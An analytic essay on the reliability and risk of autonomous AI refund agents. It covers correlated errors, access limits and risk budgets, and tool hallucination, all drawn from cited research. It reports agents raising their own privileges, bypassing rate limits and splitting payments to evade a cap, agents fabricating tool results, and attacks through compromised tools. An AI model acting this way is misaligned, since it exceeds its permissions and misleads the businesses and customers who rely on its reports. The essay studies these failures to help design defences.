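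Even a correlation of 0.01 matters when it applies to nearly 200 million pairs of refunds a day. It also has a large relative effect when errors are rare. If the shop learns that one refund was wrong, the chance that any other refund from the same day was wrong rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

A simple example of this correlation is an agent that makes no errors on ten days out of eleven and gets 1.1% of refunds wrong on the eleventh. The bad day has about 220 errors and costs $8,800. The average is still 20 errors and $800 a day, but losses on the worst 5% of days would average about $9,200, compared with about $1,190 when errors were independent. A shop that tested the agent for a week would more often than not see no errors.

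The same formula shows how little information a large number of correlated decisions can contain. The average of N quantities, each with variance σ² and with correlation ρ between every pair, has variance σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N. The average of M independent quantities has variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent quantities:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, M approaches 1/ρ and stops there.

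| Correlation between refunds | Standard deviation of daily errors | Standard deviation of daily loss at $40 per error | Effective number of independent refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | $179 | 20,000 |
| 0.0001 | 7.7 | $310 | 6,667 |
| 0.001 | 20 | $819 | 952 |
| 0.01 | 63 | $2,535 | 100 |

High volume makes losses more predictable when errors are independent, but it helps much less when they are correlated. At a correlation of 0.01, even if the shop made a million refunds a day, the standard deviation of daily errors would still be more than three times the average. Counting errors over a longer period helps more, provided that bad days occur independently of one another. Over a year, the shop would then expect 7,300 errors, give or take about 1,200, compared with give or take 85 if all errors were independent. If the same flaw lasts for weeks, the yearly total is even less predictable.

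Some shared causes produce no visible clusters. An agent that has always misread the rule on opened cosmetics might make about 15 errors every day, and the daily count would look the same as if the errors were independent. The correlation matters before launch, when the shop does not know whether its agent has such a flaw. That one unknown affects thousands of decisions, so the uncertainty does not average out as the number of decisions grows.

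### How far models share their errors

The shop needs to know how correlated one agent's decisions are across different cases. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) tested something close to this, whether models tend to get groups of benchmark questions right or wrong together. Within a single model, independently drawn answers showed no detectable pattern. A pattern appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt.

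This is mildly reassuring for tasks that have little in common. But a refund agent uses the same instructions and policy for every customer, and its cases are far more alike than benchmark questions. The correlation between its errors could easily be higher than Ali's result suggests, and a correlation of only 0.001 would be enough to matter.

Most other studies measure whether different models, or several copies of one model, get the same question wrong. This matters when a company hopes that a second model will catch the first one's errors, and when many companies rely on similar models. Researchers call this widespread reliance "monoculture", after the farming of a single crop that one disease can destroy.

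*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models in that study scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

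Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate the problem, because test writers make the wrong options tempting. But models also share errors on questions without answer options. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. Repeated answers from one model scattered independently around that model's average for the question, but the averages of different models erred in the same direction, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Averaging repeated answers can therefore remove the scatter, but not the error that the models share.

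*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet against one another on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70. By the formula for the effective number, the ten copies were equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. Extra copies add almost nothing, because the effective number can't rise above 1/0.70, which is also about 1.4. Markets with 40 copies were no more accurate than markets with 5.

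Mixing models helped somewhat. The correlation between different models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GLM-4 9B) was 0.40, which makes ten forecasters worth about 2.2 independent ones. Begin and colleagues trace much of the problem to preference optimisation, a stage of training that teaches a model to favour the answers people prefer. In one family of models, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. All these models are small and old by current standards, and the questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Copies of a model that has absorbed a misconception will all repeat it, so 1.4 is probably too low for ordinary questions.

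Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found similar correlations between larger models. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro compares this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, and concludes that the three models behave almost like one.

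That conclusion seems too strong. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1). Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, because only the outcome would vary. So some of the measured correlation reflects how unpredictable the events were. The human figures also come from other research, which may not be comparable.

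Newer models don't seem to have become less alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.90 between the deviations of eight top-performing models across 62 tasks, and 0.84 after allowing for the difficulty of each question. A company can still reduce errors somewhat by choosing models that differ from one another. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models construct their responses. Under majority vote, groups of five chosen for diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability. This gain is useful but much smaller than five independent models would provide.

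Shared errors also affect who bears the harm. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people independently, only about 0.3% would have gotten none. The total number of rejections is the same in both cases, but correlation concentrates them on the same people. If hundreds of shops run refund agents on the same model, a fault in that model could hit all of them in the same week, so an insurer could not treat them as separate risks.

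### Shared errors can be easier to fix

Correlated errors are easier to find and correct, which the variance formula doesn't account for. When errors share a cause, they form a pattern, and the shop can remove them all by correcting that cause. Twenty unrelated errors a day have to be found and corrected separately.

In the example with one bad day in eleven, the agent makes about nine errors an hour on the bad day and none on the others. If the shop notices within three hours and stops the agent, it has about 28 errors instead of 220. The average falls from 20 errors a day to 2.5, and the expected loss falls from $800 to about $100. The shop could automate this with a rule that withdraws the agent's autonomy after a cluster of errors. With quick detection, correlated errors could cost the shop much less than the same number of independent ones.

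All of this depends on the error lasting only three hours. The shop will probably learn about wrongly refused refunds from complaints the same day, but wrongly paid ones could go unnoticed for much longer. The steady misreading of the cosmetics rule might last for months, because it never makes the daily count jump.

Wang and colleagues found a case in which people often missed a common cause of failure. In 26 of 58 failed runs in one public collection, a content filter at the model's provider crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A simple text search found all 26 crashes, but the people who labelled the collection blamed some other agent in 21 of the 25 runs, perhaps because they judged each run separately.

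A correction also affects every refund at once, so a mistaken correction becomes a new common cause of errors. The shop can limit this risk by trying the new instructions on a few hundred refunds before applying them to all 20,000.

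## What limited access prevents and what it leaves

When a shop tries new instructions on a few hundred refunds first, it limits how much it can lose to a mistake before anyone notices. Restricting an agent's access also limits the damage from a mistake, but it does so permanently and whatever the cause. If the restrictions only limit what each action can do, though, losses from many actions can still add up.

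### Three kinds of limit

A bounded-access agent's permissions can limit a single decision in two ways. A limit on reach determines which tools, records and recipients the agent can use. For example, the refund agent might be able to pay only the card the customer originally used. A limit on each action, such as the $100 cap, determines how much one permitted action can do.

A total limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given period, or how much those actions can add up to. It restricts volume rather than access, so an agent with limited access may not have one.

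These limits are reliable only if software outside the model enforces them. If the shop just writes "never pay more than $100" in the agent's instructions, the model may misinterpret the instruction or fail to follow it. OWASP recommends that the systems receiving an agent's requests check whether each one is allowed, instead of relying on the model to decide.

Even with the $100 cap, the shop would lose $2 million in a day if the agent wrongly paid out $100 in each of its 20,000 decisions. The shop could lose even more if a fault made the agent pay the same refunds repeatedly.

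Suppose the shop normally pays out $700,000 a day and sets a daily limit of $800,000. Wrong payments can then never cost more than $800,000 in a day, however many errors the agent makes. That maximum is 1,000 times the expected loss of $800, but the shop can't set the limit much lower because it has to leave room for legitimate refunds.

A limit over a shorter period can stop a sudden fault sooner. If the agent began paying $100 in every case, it would pay out about $83,000 an hour and take almost ten hours to reach the daily limit. An hourly limit of $40,000, which is above the normal hourly total of about $29,000, would stop it after 29 minutes.

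Limits on payments don't protect customers from wrongful refusals. An agent that refused every refund would never reach any of these limits, but customers would lose up to $700,000 a day.

### The case for narrow access

The best reason to limit access is that it can rule out losses a company might not recover from. In the earlier example without a cap, one $50,000 error every 50 days cost more than all the ordinary errors combined. The cap prevents that loss even if the model gets no more accurate. The shop can also confirm that the cap works by inspecting and testing the payment software, which is far easier than showing that an agent makes a particular error less than once in a million decisions.

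Permissions can also determine whether an ordinary fault becomes dangerous. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks and simulated faults such as missing files and unavailable web pages. There was no attacker, yet 1,297 of 2,000 runs included unsafe behaviour that a language model rated as medium or high severity. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to summarise a file it had no permission to read, on a computer that granted administrator rights without a password. Agents using GPT-5 raised their own privileges in 22 of 72 runs. This would have been harder without access to administrator rights.

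Narrow access also reduces what an attacker can gain. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the records look normal because a trusted agent appears to have acted. If the agent could only pay small invoices from existing suppliers, the same attack would achieve much less.

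The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. OWASP (2026) defines "excessive agency" as giving an AI system too much functionality, permission or autonomy, and ranks it third among the risks of language-model applications, up from sixth in the previous list.

### Low stakes and large numbers

Feng and colleagues come close to arguing that an agent needs little supervision if limited access keeps the harm from each error small. At the fourth of their five levels of autonomy, an agent works alone and contacts its user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or is about to do something consequential. They consider this level ideal for work with many lower-stakes decisions, because it saves the user effort while "erroneous decisions do not impose significant risks".

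High volume alone doesn't refute this view. Suppose a clerk costs $20 an hour and would take a minute to handle each refund. Each automated decision then saves about 33 cents and has an expected loss of 4 cents. Over a day, the shop saves about $6,700 and expects to lose $800. Both amounts grow in proportion to volume, so if automating one refund is worthwhile, automating a million is too, on average.

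However, the average doesn't show that the shop keeps all the savings while its customers bear some of the losses, or that a single fault can affect thousands of refunds before anyone corrects it. Decisions that are individually small are therefore not necessarily low-stakes.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines low stakes more carefully in *Low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it.

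In his formal version, ρ is the most that one decision can change the expected value of the outcome, and k is the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from a given one. The product ρk is the damage the system can do before it can be corrected. The stakes count as low only if this product is small compared with everything at stake.

For the refund agent, ρ is about $100 if only the payment matters. If the shop corrects faults within half an hour, k is about 417 and ρk is about $42,000. If it takes 90 days, k is 1.8 million and ρk is $180 million, which is the worst case, where every decision is a wrong payment of $100. The misread rule on opened cosmetics, at 15 errors a day, would cost about $54,000 over the same 90 days. Even so, how quickly a shop corrects errors can determine whether the same $100 decision is low-stakes or high-stakes.

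Correction also affects how losses grow. Christiano's goal is a system whose total shortfall over T decisions, compared with a system that always does what people want, grows no faster than ρk√T. Four times as many decisions would then double this bound, and the average shortfall per decision would shrink towards zero. If nobody corrects the refund agent, its expected loss grows in proportion to T.

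Christiano is writing about training AI systems in general, but the distinction also applies to running a shop. Feng and colleagues' view seems right for agents whose errors people notice and correct quickly, but it is much weaker for an agent that makes thousands of decisions nobody reviews.

### Small losses that add up

Repetition is the simplest way for harm to build up despite a limit on each action. The trading firm Knight Capital had an extreme case in August 2012, with ordinary software rather than AI. A faulty update left its order-routing program unable to recognise when it had filled an order. The program sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $115 per order, not much more than the refund agent's cap.

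The SEC (2013), the US financial regulator, found that the firm's risk controls could not stop orders that together exceeded its capital thresholds. The firm also had no adequate control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. An equivalent check for the refund agent would compare the number of refunds paid with the number of customers who asked for one.

An agent may also repeat an action to get around a limit. If it decides to refund $300 for a broken chair and the tool rejects the payment, it could pay $100 three times. The customer might be owed that money, but the agent could pay a mistaken refund of $5,000 the same way. Jha and colleagues found similar behaviour in GPT-5 agents, which tried to bypass a website's restrictions in 44 of 72 runs when it rejected their requests for being too frequent. A rule allowing only one refund per item would prevent an agent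 from splitting refunds.

### Permitted actions that are wrong

Permissions cover types of action, but whether a refund is right depends on the facts of the case. The agent stayed within every limit when it refunded $60 for the cracked kettle instead of sending a new one. The payment software can check whether the order exists, what the item cost and whether the shop has already refunded it. Each check blocks some wrong payments that the permissions alone would allow.

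The software can't check everything, though. The order records don't show whether the kettle was cracked, and only the customer's message shows which remedy they wanted. If fixed rules could settle every case, the shop wouldn't need a language model to decide.

The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is supposed to maximise a computer system's uptime, so it disables security updates to avoid restarts. The shop could forbid its own agents to disable updates, but only if somebody had foreseen the problem. If an agent needed permission to postpone updates for good reasons, the same permission would also let it postpone them for bad reasons.

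### Effects outside the system

An agent can cause harm without using any tool. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

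In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

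The chatbot only provided information, so a cap on its payments would have made no difference. The airline lost money because a customer acted on the chatbot's answer and the airline was legally responsible for that answer. If 1,000 travellers had relied on the same answer and suffered the same loss, the damages would have been about C$650,000.

The case is a limited guide to agents. Air Canada didn't explain what kind of chatbot it had, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and Moffatt had to show negligence, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Many claims over wrong answers would fail at least one of those tests. A customer whose claim fails may still have lost money, but the company doesn't have to repay it.

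### Read-only agents

Preventing an agent from changing anything is one of the strictest limits on its reach, but it doesn't determine how independently the agent works. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* separates autonomy from agency, which is similar to access, and notes that an agent can be high in one and low in the other.

However, the four categories in the matrix don't allow for this. AWS illustrates them with an agent that arranges meetings:

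- In Scope 1, it only looks for free times.
- In Scope 2, it books a meeting after its user approves.
- In Scope 3, it books without asking.
- In Scope 4, it learns from a summary of an earlier meeting that people need to meet again, and books a time unprompted.

Agency and autonomy rise together across the four levels, from none to limited, high and full. The refund agent has narrow access but full autonomy, so it doesn't fit any of them.

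Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Cloud Security Alliance), criticises AWS's first category because it covers read-only agents but assumes that a person starts each task. He gives the example of a fraud-detection agent that can read payment data but can't block a transaction. The agent analyses millions of transactions a day and decides for itself what to investigate. Huang proposes a grid with access (read, write or both) on one axis and three levels of autonomy on the other.

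This is an improvement, but Huang's scoring system also has problems. It multiplies 1 to 3 points for what an agent can do with data by 1 to 3 points for autonomy. The fraud agent scores 3 and an agent that can write but needs approval for each change scores 2, yet Huang considers the fraud agent inherently less risky.

The score also leaves out volume, although Huang separately recommends limits on queries. If the fraud agent read 5 million transactions a day and wrongly flagged 0.01% of them, it would flag 500 legitimate payments a day. If the bank's staff usually froze the card after a warning, the agent could harm hundreds of customers a day even though it couldn't write to any record.

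### A cumulative risk budget

A different approach is to limit the total risk of an agent's actions. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) point out in *RATION* that an agent can do harm even when every action is permitted. For example, an agent allowed to restart a service could restart it so often that nobody can use it. They propose measuring the risk of each action and comparing the running total with a threshold for the task or the agent. The idea of basing access on measured risk goes back at least to a 2004 report for the US government.

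RATION, their working version, sets a budget for each task before the agent begins. A language model extracts explicit limits from the user's request, such as at most three emails or $200 per transfer, and assigns the task to a category. Records of earlier runs in that category determine which tools the agent may use and provide thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact third parties, and the number of tokens processed. By default, each threshold is the 95th percentile of the earlier runs.

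While the agent works, ordinary software without a language model checks every tool call. It blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit or uses a forbidden tool. If a call would exceed one of the thresholds based on earlier runs, the software holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and then raises that threshold by half. An agent that persisted could therefore continue, and after five interventions the threshold would be about 7.6 times the original.

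Du and colleagues tested RATION mainly against attacks, but also on two of the error scenarios from *Agent Meltdowns*. In one, a web page the user had requested did not exist. The agent did something unsafe, typically probing other parts of the website, in 83.3% of runs without RATION and 0% with it. The rate with the best of the other defences was 25%. In the other scenario, a website rejected the agent's requests as too frequent, and RATION reduced unsafe runs from 11.1% to 0%. With RATION, the agent also completed every task when no error occurred.

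The missing-page scenario had only 12 tasks. Ten runs were unsafe without RATION and none were with it. That difference is too large to be luck, but it doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If RATION still allowed unsafe behaviour in 10% of runs, 12 runs would all be safe about 28% of the time. In the other scenario, which had 18 tasks, unsafe runs fell from two to none, which could easily be chance. All the runs used one model, GPT-5.4, in one agent system, and a smaller model judged which were unsafe.

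It is also unclear how much the cumulative thresholds contributed. Du and colleagues tested RATION's parts separately against attacks but not on the error scenarios. In a set of telecom tasks, limits on individual actions, taken from the user's request, reduced the attack success rate from 42.3% to 17.2%. Explicit limits on totals reduced it to 14.7%, and restricting the tools reduced it to 6.4%. Adding the thresholds based on earlier runs left it at 6.4%. In another set of tasks, adding them reduced the rate from 5.9% to 1.4%.

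RATION's budgets apply to each task, and each refund the agent issues is a separate task, so 20,000 refunds could each stay within budget while the day's loss kept growing. The shop would have to keep a running total across all refunds. RATION also checks only tool calls, so it would not have stopped the Air Canada chatbot's answer. In one of Du and colleagues' tests, an attacker changed a billing tool's description, and the agent told a customer that a $75.89 bill was $80.00.

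Even a daily budget would miss the agent's ordinary errors. Suppose the shop based its threshold on past daily payments, which averaged $700,000, and that individual payments varied independently with a standard deviation of $30. Daily payments would then have a standard deviation of about $4,200 and a 95th percentile of about $707,000. The expected loss of $800 a day is too small to stand out from that variation. The past payments would also have included this loss, so the threshold would already allow for it.

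## Hallucination as a cause of wrong decisions

Payment limits miss most of the refund agent's 20 errors a day because a wrong refund usually looks like any other refund. To prevent these errors, the shop has to know what causes them. Some come from misread intent, as with the cracked kettle, and others from hallucination, in which the agent relies on unsupported information.

### Three places where an agent can hallucinate

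Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, distinguish hallucinations in planning, in using a tool, and in interpreting what the tool returned. The refund agent could pay wrongly because of any of them:

- Planning: a customer asks to return a lamp and gives no reason. The agent assumes that the lamp arrived broken and refunds it under the rule for damaged goods.
- Tool use: a customer forgets to give an order number, so the agent makes one up. It might also call a tool that the shop doesn't have.
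- Interpretation: the order lookup returns a blank price, and the agent tells the customer that the lamp cost $54 and refunds that amount.

A wrong refund can also follow from a correct inference. If a warehouse worker scans an empty box as a returned kettle, the agent will read that the kettle has arrived and refund the customer. The records support the refund, and a more accurate model would probably make it too, so the shop has to fix its scanning rather than the model.

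Researchers define hallucination differently. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as hallucinated whenever it ends in a plausible but wrong answer, and one of its categories covers incorrect messages from the user. Hallucination rates from different studies may therefore measure different things.

### Why narrower permissions don't remove it

When the agent refunds the unbroken lamp, it acts on a false belief but stays within every limit, as with the kettle. Checking its permissions would therefore not reveal the error.

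Ordinary software stops some hallucinated actions, because a tool that doesn't exist can't run and a lookup with a made-up order number will usually fail. An invented input that happens to be valid, such as another customer's order number, is more dangerous. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, simulated this by altering one detail of an agent's first tool call after the model had written it, such as by replacing one city with another. In runs where the tools raised no error, the share of wrong final answers rose from 26% to 71%. The agents could have noticed that the result was for the wrong city and repeated the call, but they rarely did. The seven models in this experiment are now old, and newer ones may notice more often.

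Taking tools away can even create an opportunity to hallucinate. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked models to use tools they didn't have. Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, responded as if it had the tool in 34.8% of cases, and the newer Qwen3-8B did so in 4.1%. If the shop removed the refund tool, the agent could no longer make wrong payments, but it might still tell a customer the money was on its way, which could leave the shop with the same problem as Air Canada.

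### How often agents invent inputs

Researchers have counted invented inputs on a large scale in programming agents, because it is easy to check whether a file or function exists. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 public runs containing 120,801 tool calls. About 8% of the calls relied on something that wasn't there or didn't fit the tool. At least one such call appeared in 32% of successful runs and 47% of failed ones.

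Most of these errors are visible because the call fails and returns an error message. When agents recovered, they typically needed three steps. But in 30% of the cases Shan and colleagues traced, the agent never retried the call and eventually failed the task.

They also built a program that checks each call before it runs. In a test on 2,508 actions, 94% of the calls it flagged were real hallucinations, and judging by its scores, it caught about 72% of all the hallucinations. When the program told agents exactly what was missing, they corrected at least 95% of the flagged calls. The shop could similarly check that an order number exists and belongs to the customer who is writing. This wouldn't help with the lamp, because no record shows whether it was broken.

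### When a tool returns nothing usable

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model reports when its tool fails. The study asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, for values it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made every tool call fail. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model either presented an unsupported value as the answer or gave a false reason for not answering. In nearly all of these cases, it presented an unsupported value.

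The misreporting rate depended mostly on whether the tool returned an error message. When it did, the model never misreported the result. When the tool indicated success but replaced the value with the word "REDACTED", the model misreported the result 45.3% of the time. The rate averaged about 19% over six kinds of failure without an error message.

Suppose the shop's order lookup returns an unusable record, with no error message, for one refund in 1,000. That would affect 20 refunds a day, and at a rate of 19%, the agent would misreport about four of them. The shop might prevent most of these errors by making the lookup return a proper error message, without changing the model. Sethi and colleagues expect this to work but haven't tested it.

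An extra instruction for the model to state whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering reduced the rate from 14.1% to 0.87%. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a way to report failure, only reduced the rate to between 4.5% and 6.5%. None of the nine agent frameworks examined included instructions for handling a tool failure, so easy improvements may still be possible.

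However, every tool call in this test failed, so the results can't show how often the instruction would make an agent report a failure when the tool had worked. Such false reports would leave valid refunds unpaid.

### When no tool runs at all

An agent may also report a result without having run any tool. Gurram measured this in 13 models, most of them now well out of date, using simulated tools for tasks such as checking the weather and booking appointments. The share of runs with a fabricated result ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes 3 8B, a small open model. These are low estimates, because Gurram's detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge found.

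Much of the problem came from the software around the models. An agent should write a tool call, stop, and wait for the result before it answers. Gurram's software didn't force the model to stop, so the model could write the call and a final answer together. The software then accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could start.

The nine models that Gurram classes as proprietary had 469 runs in which no tool ran. In 462 of them, the model wrote the tool call and the answer together. The judge counted 272 of the 469 runs as fabrications, so the model wrote both together in at least 265 of the fabrications. The choice of model still mattered, since GPT-4o used a tool in all 50 of its runs with the same software. But Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software, compared with 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls.

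A hallucination rate therefore depends on both the model and its software. The shop can't assume that a published rate for its model applies to the refund agent, and it should measure the rate again whenever it changes the tools or the program that runs them.

### Rates for recent models

*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often four recent models chose a wrong or nonexistent tool. Each model received about 1,000 requests, with a list of at most ten tools that always included the right one. The table shows the rate for each model.

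| Model | Original tools | Right tool renamed | Similar tools added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 19.6% | 13.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9% | 26.7% | 17.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6% | 25.6% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 31.4% | 20.3% |

The shop can't use these figures to estimate how many refunds would be wrong. A refund agent uses the same few tools all day, and a call to a nonexistent tool moves no money. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning, which a shop might leave on. Comparing the columns is more informative. Changing only the right tool's name, for example from "book_flight" to "trip_reservation", made errors roughly four to five times as common.

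The likely reason is that models favor certain tool names. When Qi and colleagues asked smaller models to call a tool without showing them a list of tools, the models tended to give the same name each time. When the real tool had a different name, Llama 3.1 8B chose wrongly in 18% of cases where this preference was weakest and 79% where it was strongest. When the real name matched the preferred one, the error rate stayed near 5%. A software update that renames the refund tool could therefore cause many errors on the same day.

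Some remedies reinforce these habits. Qi and colleagues use the term "hallucination escape" for cases where a remedy reduces errors with one version of the tools but increases them enough with other versions to cancel the gain. They tested five existing remedies on two small models. With the original tools, the rate of wrong choices fell by an average of 8 percentage points. With five altered versions, it rose by an average of 2.7 points, and no remedy lowered the average across all six versions. A shop that tested a remedy only with its current tools would see the improvement but miss the additional errors that occur when the tools change.

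Their own method, EscapeGuard, detects a conflict between the model's habit and the current tools, then increases the weight the model gives to the tool descriptions. For Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the average error rate from 41.4% to 17.2%. It changes calculations inside the model, so a shop that rents a proprietary model over the internet couldn't apply it.

### Does training for reasoning make it worse?

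Yin and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on tasks that required tools, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. One version wrote out its reasoning before acting, and the other acted directly. They asked both to use tools that weren't available. The hallucination rate rose from 34.8% before training to 90.2% for the version that reasoned, but only to 41.4% for the other. Training the model to reason about mathematics problems, with no tools involved, also raised the rate.

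This suggests that reasoning itself contributes to the problem, but the version that reasoned also learned the task much better. Its score rose from 0.22 to 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the other version. Some of the extra hallucination could therefore come from how much the training changed the model.

Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off avoids this difficulty and shows a smaller effect. When no tool was available, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 4.1% to 5.4%, only about four more of the 296 requests, and Qwen3-32B's from 5.1% to 8.8%. When the models had one irrelevant tool, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 36.2% to 56.8% and Qwen3-32B's from 46.6% to 50.7%.

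The experiment is good evidence that reasoning can increase tool hallucination in small open models, but much weaker evidence about current frontier models, whose developers may train them to report that a tool is missing. Reasoning also has benefits, such as preventing the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, so a shop should test both settings before turning it off.

### Can a model tell where it went wrong?

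Abstaining when unsure could prevent many wrong refunds, but only if doubtful refunds can be identified. A language model could look for the errors. Liu and colleagues tested this on 693 agent runs that averaged 7.6 steps, and 443 of the runs contained a hallucination. They asked 13 models whether each run contained a hallucination and, if so, which step had caused the wrong result.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at finding the step where a hallucination occurred, with 41.1% correct, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Tool-use errors were the hardest to locate. The five proprietary models averaged 11.6% on them, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 19.4%. GPT-5 correctly judged whether a run contained a hallucination 70.6% of the time, but always answering yes would have scored 63.9%.

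These results are outdated because all 13 models are from 2025 or earlier. Liu and colleagues also made the test deliberately hard by leaving out every run on which four AI judges agreed. Their human annotators initially agreed on the responsible step only 77.9% of the time. Showing GPT-5 one step at a time improved its score from 32.7% to 42.7% but used more than three times as many tokens.

Qiu and colleagues tested somewhat newer models on agent runs, half of which contained a hallucination. GPT-5.4 had the best score in English, 72.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best in Chinese, 64.6%. Most of the hallucinations were created by altering real runs, so performance on natural errors could differ.

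The models could also answer "uncertain" about an agent run, but they almost never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" for 93% of English descriptions of things that don't exist, but for only about 1% of the English agent runs, even though it was wrong about more than a quarter of those runs. A shop that relied on a model's "uncertain" answers to catch an agent's errors would probably miss most of them.

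### What abstaining costs

Abstaining always reduces the number of wrong answers, even if the agent chooses the cases at random. If the refund agent passed a random 5% of its cases to clerks, the clerks would handle 1,000 cases a day, and the agent would make about 19 errors instead of 20. At one minute per case and $20 an hour, the clerks would cost $333 a day to prevent one $40 error.

The savings depend heavily on which cases the agent passes to clerks. In the earlier example, 1,000 disputed returns accounted for 16 of the day's 20 errors. If the agent passed on only those, and the clerks made no mistakes, it would prevent $640 of losses for the same $333. When a case takes a clerk one minute, abstaining saves money if the chance of an error exceeds about 0.8%, which is the cost of that minute divided by the $40 lost per error. Disputed returns are above that threshold, with an error rate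 of 1.6%, but if each took two minutes, the clerks would cost $667, slightly more than the losses prevented.

Gurram's results show that an abstention rule can reduce wrong answers mostly by making an agent answer fewer tasks. The rule stopped an agent after its second tool error, or if its answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, it abstained on 33.5% of tasks, and wrong answers fell from 55.8% of all tasks to 32.8%. Random abstention at the same rate would have reduced them to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from how the rule chose which tasks to abstain on.

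Even that small advantage depended on a crude scoring method that looked for matching words. Gurram rescored 475 of the tasks by checking what the tools had returned. By this measure, the agent got 144 tasks right without the rule and 41 with it. The rule made the agent abstain on 186 tasks. Without the rule, the agent got 100 of those wrong, but the same number of tasks picked at random would have included about 130 wrong ones. Some of the difference is chance, since two identical runs of this model disagreed on about 15% of tasks, but the agent clearly completed much less work with the rule, for little or no improvement in accuracy.

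Training a model to report that it lacks a tool can also make it worse at ordinary tool tasks. When Yin and colleagues trained the version that hallucinated in 90.2% of cases this way, the rate fell to 55.8%, but its score on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34, even though the training included examples in which the right response was to use the tool. Simply instructing the model not to use tools it didn't have reduced the rate only to 87.5%.

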